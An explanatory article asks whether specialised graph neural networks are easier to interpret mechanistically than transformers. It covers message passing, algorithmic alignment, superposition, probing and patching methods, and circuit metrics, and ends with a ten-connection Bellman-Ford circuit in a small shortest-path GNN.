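# Are Specialised Neural Networks Easier to Interpret than General Ones, and Do the Gains Transfer?

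## What is a specialised architecture, and why might it be easier to inspect?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Anyone who has the network's files can look up every number in that series, but can't easily tell from the numbers what each part of the network does. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what each part computes and how. Most of this research concerns transformers, the general-purpose design behind large language models. A smaller body of work examines specialised networks, whose design copies the structure of one kind of problem, in the hope that they are easier to understand and that some of the findings will also apply to general-purpose networks.

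Finding the shortest path in a graph shows the difference. For example, a graph might have four nodes, A, B, C and D, joined by five edges of these lengths: A–B 1, A–C 4, B–C 2, B–D 5, C–D 1. The shortest route from A to D goes through B and then C, and has length 4.

A graph neural network (GNN) receives this problem as a graph. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each of the four nodes, and repeatedly revises each vector using the vectors of the adjacent nodes, so an investigator knows where to find the vector for node C. A transformer that takes text receives the same problem as a string, such as "A B 1, A C 4, B C 2, B D 5, C D 1", cut into tokens, and keeps one vector for each token. Node C occurs three times in that string. Training may or may not lead the transformer to collect everything about C in one place, and an investigator has to settle that before asking anything else.

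The *weights* of a network are the numbers set during training, which then stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes from one particular input. The *architecture* fixes, before any training, which activations feed into which calculation and which calculations reuse the same weights. Architecture is one source of *inductive bias*, which Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, describe as whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the data. A fully connected layer, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, has a weak inductive bias. A convolutional layer, the usual choice for images, applies one local rule at every position of a grid. A graph network takes its connections from the input graph. Battaglia and colleagues also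 warn that a bias that does not suit the problem can worsen performance.

### From message passing to attention

The revision step of a GNN has a standard form. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) introduced it as a common description for at least eight existing models, and in current notation it reads:

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi\Big(h_i^{\ell},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \psi\big(h_i^{\ell},\, h_j^{\ell},\, e_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

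The vector $h_i^{\ell}$ is node $i$'s vector after $\ell$ rounds, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of that node's neighbours. The function $\psi$ builds a message from the two nodes' vectors and from $e_{ij}$, the data on the edge between them (in the example, its length). The operator $\bigoplus$ combines the messages regardless of their order, for example by taking their sum, mean, maximum or minimum. The function $\phi$ then computes the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message. Both $\psi$ and $\phi$ are usually small neural networks, and every node uses the same ones.

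Suppose each vector held only the shortest distance from A found so far, $\psi$ added the edge length, and $\bigoplus$ and $\phi$ kept the smallest value. After one round, B would hold 1 and C would hold 4. In the second round, C would drop to 3, because the path through B has length 1 + 2, and D would receive 5. In the third, D would drop to 4, the correct distance. This is the Bellman-Ford algorithm. Each round carries information one edge further, so a network with only two rounds would get the distance to D wrong.

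A transformer fits the same mould. Its central operation, self-attention, updates the vector of token $i$ with a weighted sum over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all tokens:

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi\Big(h_i^{\ell},\ \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} w_{ij}\, W_V h_j^{\ell}\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(W_Q h_i^{\ell} \cdot W_K h_j^{\ell}\big)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} \exp\big(W_Q h_i^{\ell} \cdot W_K h_k^{\ell}\big)}$$

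Training sets the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the attention weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s intake that comes from token $j$. As Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, points out, this is message passing with a sum for $\bigoplus$ and with every token as a neighbour of every other, in other words on a complete graph. (The fit is slightly loose, because the denominator makes each message depend on all the tokens and not just on two.)

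A general attention layer can also be turned into a specialised one. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, observed that attention among all the nodes of a graph discards the graph's structure, so they let each node attend only to its neighbours. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, write this restriction as a single extra term, a large negative number (on the order of minus a billion) added before the softmax to the score of every pair of nodes not joined by an edge. The attention weight of such a pair falls to practically zero, and the result is a graph attention network.

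So the two families differ by degree, and researchers can build models in between. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, built four models from the same transformer code: one with fixed attention to neighbours, one with learned attention to neighbours, one with attention to all nodes but a bonus for near ones, and one with no restriction. When attention was free, the learned flow of information tended not to match the input graph. A mask therefore guarantees where information can have come from, which training alone does not.

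But all four of those models still had one vector per node. The transformer in the opening example also differs from a GNN in that its complete graph connects tokens rather than the nodes of the problem. Turning the graph into text is a bigger change than removing a mask.

### What "domain-specific" can mean

People call a network domain-specific when its wiring builds in the structure of a kind of problem, when its training data come from one narrow field, or when it is small. These properties are largely independent. A standard transformer trained only on lists of edges has general wiring and very narrow data. GNNs have specialised wiring, but Joshi lists molecular modelling, recommendation systems and transport networks among their uses. Both kinds of network can be large or small.

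The distinction matters because the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered tend to be specialised in every sense at once. The shortest-path GNN in *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) has two layers and was trained on a few graphs of at most six nodes, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. If such a network is easy to interpret, its wiring is only one of several possible causes. It helps to use "specialised" only for the wiring, regardless of the network's data or size.

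### Reasons to expect easier inspection

Battaglia and colleagues argued early on that the behaviour of graph networks "tends to be more interpretable", because the entities and relations the networks work with often correspond to things that people understand, such as physical objects. The same goes for a network that keeps a set of activations for each square of a board. An investigator who suspects that the network marks a square as dangerous knows which activations to look at. However, Battaglia and colleagues were stating an expectation that they did not test. It appears in their paper's section on open questions, with a pointer to one example of visualisation and a call for further work.

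Shared weights are another reason a GNN might be easier to inspect. He and colleagues note that a GNN applies the same functions at every node, so a single neuron has one activation per node on each input, and they can treat all of these as one neuron with one role. An explanation of that neuron then applies to a graph of six nodes as well as to one of two hundred. This is an advantage over a fully connected network, but a smaller one over a transformer, which also applies the same weights to every token. Some GNNs also share weights over time by running one layer repeatedly, which leaves one step to explain instead of the dozen in a standard transformer, where each layer has different weights.

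When the task is a textbook problem, the investigator also has a reference algorithm, and so knows beforehand what a correct procedure looks like. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay by one of the researchers who started this line of work, lists this among the attractions of such tasks. This advantage comes from the task, so a transformer trained on shortest paths would have it too. But a GNN matches the algorithm more closely. One round of message passing has the same structure as one pass of Bellman-Ford, so the investigator can compare the two step by step and node by node.

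The last reason is that each part of a well-matched network has less to learn. This one has a theory behind it.

### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, asked why GNNs do far better than plain multilayer perceptrons on new examples in many reasoning tasks. A multilayer perceptron, which is a stack of fully connected layers, can represent any function that a GNN can. They argued that a network learns a task easily when its layout matches the steps of an algorithm for the task. To imitate Bellman-Ford, a GNN needs to learn only one update, an addition followed by a minimum, because its wiring already repeats that update, whereas a multilayer perceptron has to learn the entire loop.

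The definition makes this exact. Let a network have $n$ modules, and let $g$ be the function it should compute. The network aligns with $g$ at level $M$ if there are functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ such that putting them in place of the modules makes the network compute $g$, and

$$n \cdot \max_i\, \mathcal{C}(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \leq M$$

where $\mathcal{C}(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the number of training examples that module $i$ needs to learn $f_i$ to within an error $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. A small $M$ means good alignment. A single hard step spoils it, because the formula charges every module at the price of the most difficult one.

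Xu and colleagues proved that a network aligned at level $M$ can learn $g$ from $M$ examples, with error and failure probability of the same order as before. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another with correct intermediate answers, which is not how people usually train networks. Their experiments used ordinary training, and the networks still ranked as the theory predicts. Only GNNs with enough rounds generalised on a task that called for dynamic programming, the technique of building a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems. On subset sum, a problem with no known efficient algorithm, the GNNs failed as well. For the comparison with transformers, it matters that their GNN connected every pair of objects, so its alignment came from working on pairs and repeating the step, not from a mask.

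Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) reached a similar idea through experiments in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*. They trained networks to reproduce each intermediate step of an algorithm as well as its answer, using graphs of 20 nodes, and then tested them on graphs of up to 100. For shortest paths, each network had to predict, for every node, the node before it on the best route. On the largest graphs, a GNN that combined messages by taking their maximum was right 91% of the time, averaged over the steps, compared with 44% for the same GNN with a mean and 38% with a sum. Masked attention reached 47% and attention over the full graph 43%, although the full-graph version had a separate attention head for unconnected pairs and so was not quite a standard transformer. The mask made a difference of four percentage points, while using a maximum instead of a mean made a difference of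 more than forty. A maximum suits this task because the algorithm picks one best neighbour at each step.

The idea is older than either paper. The Gradient's essay traces it to the neural Turing machine, a design that imitated a computer's memory, and attributes that machine's decline to having too many unfamiliar parts at once. The later *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) tries to make alignment more precise by describing it as a match between a diagram of the network's computation and a diagram of the algorithm's.

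This theory bounds the number of examples a network needs and implies that following the algorithm is one easy way to solve the task. It does not address interpretability, so it leaves open whether a trained network actually follows the algorithm and whether inspecting the network would reveal that.

### Reasons for doubt

After one round of message passing, a node's vector contains information from each of its neighbours, after two rounds from the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) starts from the problem that message passing mixes signals and the individual numbers in a GNN's vectors rarely match human concepts. We can tell from the wiring which vector belongs to C, but not what the numbers in it mean.

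They may be hard to read because of *superposition*, which is unrelated to graphs. Interpretability researchers often think of a *feature*, some property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. Superposition is the storage of more features than that space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with others. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. When one of them is present at strength 1, a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5, and a nonlinear function that turns negative values into zero removes the error. When two are present together at strength 1, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes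 little error if features are rare and seldom coincide, but much more if they are common.

With superposition, no single number in the vector belongs to a single feature. How much superposition occurs in large networks is still an open question. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), focuses instead on how wide a layer must be for the features to be recovered despite interference.

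Features can also share directions in GNNs. Pertl and colleagues found this in three common types of GNN trained on tasks with clear-cut graph concepts. The amount of overlap changed with the width of the network, and the shape of the graph affected the overlap between node-level features. Sharper pooling, the step that merges all the node vectors into one for the whole graph, reduced the sharing. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to design interpretable networks, but it compares design choices within GNNs, not GNNs with transformers.

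A more basic objection is that a network's wiring rules out some algorithms but doesn't determine which of the others it learns. For example, two rounds of message passing cannot carry information across three edges. Saldyt and Kambhampati observe that in a standard graph attention network, edge data affect only how much attention a neighbour gets, not the content of its message, so there is no natural place to add up distances along a path. Within such limits, training can settle on anything that works. The Gradient's essay says that GNNs easily pick up "clever hacks" suited to their training graphs. Its author and his colleagues found one such shortcut in a network trained both to compute distances and to run a breadth-first search, which finds the nodes reachable from the start. The network worked out reachability from the distances.

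Even when a GNN executes an algorithm perfectly, each of its rounds may not correspond to one step of the algorithm. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a certain kind of GNN can learn Bellman-Ford and several other algorithms exactly, but this GNN works on individual bits, so one step of the algorithm can take many rounds. The one-to-one correspondence that made the GNN look easy to check is therefore a property of particular designs.

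### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose that someone does take a specialised network apart successfully. Whether this helps with other networks depends on what is supposed to carry over.

A finding might transfer if the same mechanism appears elsewhere. He et al. trained a GNN on seven textbook algorithms at once and found that related tasks shared some circuit components, where a *circuit* is a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour. This finding carries over between tasks, although within a single network.

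The method might be what transfers. He and colleagues located their circuits with attribution patching, a quick way of estimating how much each connection matters, which other researchers had developed on language models. The main change they needed was to average the scores over the graph's nodes. The technique worked on GNNs as well as transformers, even though the circuits it had found in language models did not transfer.

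Or it might be a tool already fitted to one network. For example, a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from activations, might recover each node's distance from the start in one GNN. If we swap two of that GNN's hidden neurons and rewire their connections to match, the new network computes exactly the same function by the same mechanism, but the old probe reads from the wrong neurons. Two training runs from different random starting points can differ in this way, so a fitted tool may fail even where the finding holds.

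## How can one tell that one network is easier to inspect than another?

An investigator has to know that the explanations of two networks are correct before calling one network easier to explain, since wrong explanations are often the easiest to find. Observing activations provides only weak evidence for an explanation. A much stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the explanation correctly predicts what the network then does.

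### Reading activations and fitting probes

The simplest method is to run the network on some inputs and look at its activations. Suppose one neuron of a shortest-path GNN has increasing values at nodes A, B, C and D of the example graph. The neuron may store the distance from A (0, 1, 3, 4) or the number of edges on the best route (0, 1, 2, 3), since both rise in the same order.

A probe does this more systematically. The investigator collects the node vectors $h$ and the true distances from many graphs, and fits a formula such as $\hat{d} = w \cdot h + b$ to most of them. If the formula also predicts the distances in the remaining graphs, the vectors contain the distance in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The formula has to be simple, because a large enough probe could compute the distances itself from other information in the vectors. The investigator should also fit the same probe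 to an untrained network for comparison, because message passing with random weights also spreads edge lengths around the graph, and the probe may do fairly well even there.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. If a neuron held the exact distance but all its outgoing weights were zero, a probe would find the distance, although deleting the neuron wouldn't change the network's output. Probes can also bias a comparison between architectures. A transformer that reads the graph as text has no fixed place for C's distance, so the investigator may have to try probes on every token and every layer, and the more probes they try, the more likely one is to score well by chance.

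### Changing activations

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a particular activation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network. One run uses the original ("clean") input, and another uses a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information. The final run repeats one of these, but replaces one component's activation with the same component's activation from the other run.

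For example, the clean input could be our four-node graph, where D is at distance 4. The corrupted input could be the same graph with the edge C–D lengthened from 1 to 10, which puts D at distance 6. If copying a component's corrupted activation into the clean run moves the answer from 4 towards 6, that component was necessary for the original answer. If copying its clean activation into the corrupted run brings back the 4, the component was sufficient to restore it. A test of necessity can miss a component that normally matters, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its loss.

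Investigators often replace a component's value with zero or its average over many inputs, rather than with its value from a corrupted input, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing, which would usually be taken to show that the selected neurons matter to the answer. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model therefore depended on a constant, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular country.

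A further drawback of zero in a shortest-path network is that it is the correct distance for the starting node, so zeroing a neuron that stores distances can mark every node as the starting node.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every connection it tests. The shortest-path GNN that He and colleagues studied has 18,240 connections between neurons, and large transformers have far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run, which computes gradients. The score of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$ is

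$$s_{ij} = (z_i' - z_i)\; g_j$$

where $z_i$ is the sending activation on the clean input and $z_i'$ its value on the corrupted input. The gradient $g_j$ is the rate at which the loss, a measure of how far the output has moved, changes with the activation at the receiving component. If the sending activation goes from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the score is $-1.5 \times 0.4 = -0.6$, or 0.6 in absolute value.

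This assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole change, which is often false. Suppose that the loss depends on the activation $z$ as $\max(0, z-1)$. Moving $z$ from 2.0 to 0.5 then lowers the loss by exactly 1. But the gradient is 1 at the clean value and 0 at the corrupted one, so the estimate is either −1.5 or 0, depending on where we take the gradient. The integrated-gradients variant takes it at $m$ points between the two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and uses the average:

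$$s_{ij}^{\mathrm{IG}} = (z_i' - z_i)\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_j(x_k), \qquad x_k = x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$$

If $z$ changes evenly between the two inputs, the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the way, and the estimate approaches $-1.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -1$, the true value. However, the calculation takes about $m$ times as long. He and colleagues used 20 points.

In a GNN, each connection gets one score per node, and the average that He and colleagues take over the set $V$ of nodes is

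$$s_{ij}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\, g_j^{\,v}$$

Here $G$ is the clean graph and $G'$ the corrupted one. Scores of −0.6, −0.2, 0 and 0 at the four nodes would average to −0.2. He and colleagues then average over many graphs and take the absolute value only at the end, so scores of 0.6 at one node and −0.6 at another cancel, and a connection that matters at both nodes can look useless. They point out that the scores can be combined in other ways. Averaging absolute values would remove this problem.

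### From scores to circuits

Circuit discovery uses such scores to pick out a part of the network. The usual procedure, according to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, is to rank the connections and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. For a circuit $C$ in a model $G$,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

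where $m$ is a measure of performance, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when patching has knocked out every component. If the full model scores 4.0, the knocked-out model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, the faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

This number depends on how strict the test is. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search had rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

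A circuit that is faithful even under a strict test may contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. One could not tell from those scores that it combines two mechanisms.

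For GNNs, researchers often report necessity and sufficiency separately. Let $\Phi_v$ be the network's prediction at node $v$, $\Phi_v^{\setminus C}$ its prediction without the circuit, and $\Phi_v^{C}$ the prediction of the circuit alone. Over $N$ predictions,

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v^{\setminus C} = \Phi_v\}, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \mathbf{1}\{\Phi_v^{C} = \Phi_v\}$$

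where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each score is the share of predictions that change. A necessary circuit has a high $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$, because removing it changes many predictions, and a sufficient one has a low $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$.

These definitions follow *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of GNNs. The preprint by He and colleagues has "≠" in place of "=" in both formulas, so a circuit whose removal changed every prediction would get a $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ of 0. This looks like a misprint, because their plot caption describes a higher $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ as more necessary and a lower $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$ as more sufficient.

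The *characterisation score* combines the two as a harmonic mean. With equal weights, as in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), it is

$$\frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Fid}^{+} \cdot (1 - \mathrm{Fid}^{-})}{\mathrm{Fid}^{+} + (1 - \mathrm{Fid}^{-})}$$

Suppose that removing a circuit changes 90 of a network's 100 predictions, and that running the circuit alone changes 20. Then $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ is 0.9, $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$ is 0.2, and the combined score, the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}^{-}$, is 1.44/1.7, or about 0.85. A harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower value, so averaging 1.0 and 0.2 this way gives 0.33, while an ordinary average gives 0.6.

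The score can mislead in three ways. A "circuit" made of the entire network gets a nearly perfect score and explains nothing, so it makes sense to compare only explanations of equal size, as *GraphFramEx* does. The score also measures agreement with the network, not with the truth, so a network that is wrong half the time can have a circuit with perfect fidelity. Finally, $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ can be higher for a worse explanation. In one test in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), where the true explanation was a known part of the input graph, $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ was highest when half of that part's edges were missing. One likely cause is that deleting pieces of a graph produces inputs unlike anything in training, and the network's response to those inputs is weak evidence of how it normally works. Deleting a circuit could cause a similar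 problem.

### Comparison with a known algorithm

A circuit can be faithful to the network even if the network doesn't follow the textbook algorithm. To test whether it does, we can make the same change in the network and the algorithm and see whether they still agree. In the example graph, Bellman-Ford has C at 3 and D at 5 after two rounds. Suppose we replace the network's activations for C with those of a node at distance 1 in some other graph. The algorithm with C set to 1 would give D a distance of 2 in the next round, so the network passes if it also outputs 2. The share of such swaps that it passes is its *interchange intervention accuracy*.

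A stricter standard is a reference network, which has the same architecture as the trained network but has weights set by hand so that it runs the algorithm exactly. An investigator can give both networks the same graphs and compare them round by round. The reference network is also a good test of the inspection methods, since a method that cannot find the algorithm in a network built to run it is unlikely to find it in a trained one.

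But the investigator has to translate between the two networks, because the trained one might store the distance multiplied by two, or spread it over five neurons. If the translation can be very flexible, a match is easy to find and is only weak evidence that the two networks work the same way. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because the trained network may run a different algorithm that is equally correct.

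### One behaviour, many explanations

All these tests can accept several incompatible explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network. They found both, in a total of 159 different placements, each with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

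When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. The message and update functions of a graph neural network (GNN) are often small, fully connected networks like the ones in this study, so they can have the same ambiguity.

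Larger models have the same problem. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", and replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from the question about the first step. In 28 cases across three language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France in the example) to the correct one (Paris). In 17 of the 28, two non-overlapping groups of these neurons were each enough to cause the change.

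Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a single copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but a circuit found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The structural differences therefore did not show that the models treat rare and common tokens differently. When the team trained small transformers that did use separate components for two rules, the same tests detected the difference.

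That evidence suggests the different circuits are harmless variants of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reached a more pessimistic result by varying the analysis instead of the inputs. Mahale used 15,840 combinations of settings from published work to search GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit. Among those that did, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance. The most common explanation was a mechanism in the model's early layers, and the next most common was one in the late layers.

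The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, while Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and we would not expect circuits of such different sizes to behave alike. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the accounts still differed about the layers in 27% of pairs, against 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information about where the mechanism is, but surprisingly little. This comparison also covers only one model and one task.

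Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that several explanations can coexist if each helps to predict or control the network. This seems the right attitude for comparing architectures, as long as the explanations of both networks have to pass the same tests.

### Turning "easier" into numbers

The most common measure of ease is the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a given accuracy, but studies count size in different units. A connection in the GNN of He and colleagues joins two neurons and carries a single number. In Mahale's study, a connection joins whole attention heads or layers and carries a vector of 768 numbers, so a ten-edge circuit there is very different from a ten-edge circuit in the GNN. Circuit size also depends heavily on the method. In Mahale's analysis, 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) came from the particular combination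 of methods used to knock out components and corrupt the input.

Another measure is the share of components that someone can label, for example as "distance from the start". A label should count only if it correctly predicts the component's activations on new inputs; otherwise, vague labels would count too. More than one label can pass this test, as the 536 interpretations per circuit in the XOR network show.

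A more demanding measure is how often an investigator correctly predicts the network's output after an intervention, such as the swap at node C. The investigator writes down each prediction before making the change. Many changes have no effect, so the fair baseline is the success rate of always predicting no effect.

Researchers have also tested directly how well people understand individual neurons in image models. Participants see some inputs that activate a neuron strongly and others that don't, then guess which of two new inputs will activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. This test only measures how understandable single neurons are, and even if every neuron were perfectly understandable, the network could still combine them in ways people can't follow.

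Researcher time, the number of hours until an explanation reaches a fixed score, is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of "easier". But it depends on the tools as well as the network. Most interpretability software is for transformers, while He and colleagues believe they were the first to automate circuit discovery for GNNs. A GNN could therefore take longer to explain today only because fewer people have tried.

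### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two networks should solve the same task and preferably receive it in the same form. If one receives a graph directly and the other receives it as text, the conversion to text could account for any difference in how easy they are to inspect. Testing a transformer that receives one vector per node would separate the effect of the input format from the effect of the architecture.

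The networks being compared should also be equally accurate, including on graphs larger than those in training. A network that fails on larger graphs may have learned a shortcut, which may well be simpler than the algorithm. If so, the comparison would favour the network that had not learned the algorithm.

Size is harder to match. A GNN that runs one layer repeatedly has far fewer weights than a transformer of the same depth and width, so the two can't be matched on depth, width and number of weights at once. The practical solution is to train both architectures at several sizes and see whether the difference in ease of inspection persists.

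Training can matter as much as architecture. In the shortest-path GNN of He and colleagues, the circuit had 73 connections after 1,000 passes through the training data, 31 after 2,000 and 10 by the end. A penalty on large weights removed the surplus connections, while the error stayed almost the same. Someone who compared the finished GNN with a transformer trained without that penalty could easily attribute this sevenfold reduction to the architecture instead of the training. Both networks should have the same training examples and penalties, and each should be trained from several random starting points.

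The analyst's effort has to be equal too: the same methods, number of attempts and stopping rule, all settled before anyone looks at the results. The corruption is the hardest part to equalise. He and colleagues keep the nodes and edges of each graph, set all the edge lengths to zero and swap the input values of the starting node and the others. Anything the network computes from the shape of the graph alone is then identical in both runs and scores zero, which is a problem for tasks that depend on that shape, such as finding the nodes whose removal would split the graph. A transformer that reads text has no exact equivalent of this corruption, since the start is a word in the prompt and the edges are tokens like any others. The best available option is to repeat the comparison with several corruptions for each network, and to trust a difference in ease only if it appears with all of them.

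## What has been found inside a graph network that computes shortest paths?

He et al. trained a small graph neural network to compute distances in a graph, then searched for the connections that perform the computation and found 10 out of 18,240. These ten connections carry out two steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, almost exactly as a textbook describes them.

### Bellman-Ford on three nodes

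An example graph has a starting node s and two other nodes, a and b. The edge s–a has length 4, s–b has length 1 and b–a has length 2, so the route from s to a through b has length 3, which is shorter than the direct edge.

Bellman-Ford keeps a provisional distance $d_v$ for every node $v$. At the start, s has distance 0 and every other node has a placeholder larger than any possible path, for which He and colleagues use 1,000. Each step then updates all the nodes at once:

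$$d_v^{(t+1)} = \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \big\{ d_u^{(t)} + w_{uv} \big\}$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set containing $v$ and its neighbours. Each node has an edge of length 0 to itself (a *self-loop*), so that it can keep its current value.

| Node | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1,000 | min(0 + 4, 1,000 + 2, 1,000) = 4 | min(0 + 4, 1 + 2, 4) = 3 |
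| b | 1,000 | min(0 + 1, 1,000 + 2, 1,000) = 1 | min(0 + 1, 4 + 2, 1) = 1 |

The first step misses the detour because b still has its placeholder. In general, after $K$ steps each node has the length of the shortest path with at most $K$ edges.

### What the minimum leaves to learn

The network is designed to combine messages by taking their minimum, so each layer has nearly the same form as a Bellman-Ford step. Taking the minimum chooses the best route and is the algorithm's only nonlinear operation. The message and update functions are small multilayer perceptrons. The message function only has to add a neighbour's distance and the edge length, and the update function only has to pass the minimum on.

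This makes a large difference on graphs unlike those in training, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain why in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They studied perceptrons that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. Beyond the range of the training data, such a perceptron's predictions quickly settle into a straight line in any direction away from the origin. (The proof covers very wide two-layer perceptrons, but experiments showed the same behaviour for other depths and widths.) A perceptron that has learned to add short lengths can therefore add long ones correctly, whereas one that has learned a curve will soon diverge from it outside that range.

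If a GNN sums its messages, its perceptrons have to compute the minimum, a nonlinear function that they can approximate within the training range but not far outside it. In the shortest-path experiments of Xu and colleagues, GNNs that took minimums performed well on unfamiliar graphs, while GNNs that used sums did not. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, gives the same explanation and adds that the training data must also be varied enough to determine the right linear function. Xu and colleagues found that even GNNs with the minimum built in made larger errors when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

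### The ten connections

The network of He and colleagues has two layers, so it can compute two steps. Each perceptron has 64 hidden neurons, and the first layer passes the second a vector of eight numbers for each node. He and colleagues trained the network on graphs of at most six nodes, nearly all of them simple paths. Training ran for 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. They tested the network on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes: small cycles, trees, random graphs and complete graphs, all with random edge lengths.

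Their test loss measures relative error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{G} \sum_{v} \left| 1 - \frac{y_v}{\Phi_v(G)} \right|$$

where $y_v$ is the true distance, $\Phi_v(G)$ is the network's answer, and the inner sum covers the nodes within two steps of the source. The full network had a loss of 0.0578. The ten connections alone did slightly better, at 0.0545, and the network without them had a loss of about 21,871. That last number is so large because the loss divides by the network's answer, which can be close to zero. We shouldn't read anything into its exact size, but the output was clearly useless.

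Each layer has five of the ten connections. Two bring a neighbour's distance and the edge length into the same neuron, which adds them. A third passes the sum to the minimum operation, and the last two carry the result through the update function. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already calculated, in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, that no smaller circuit could compute shortest paths in this architecture.

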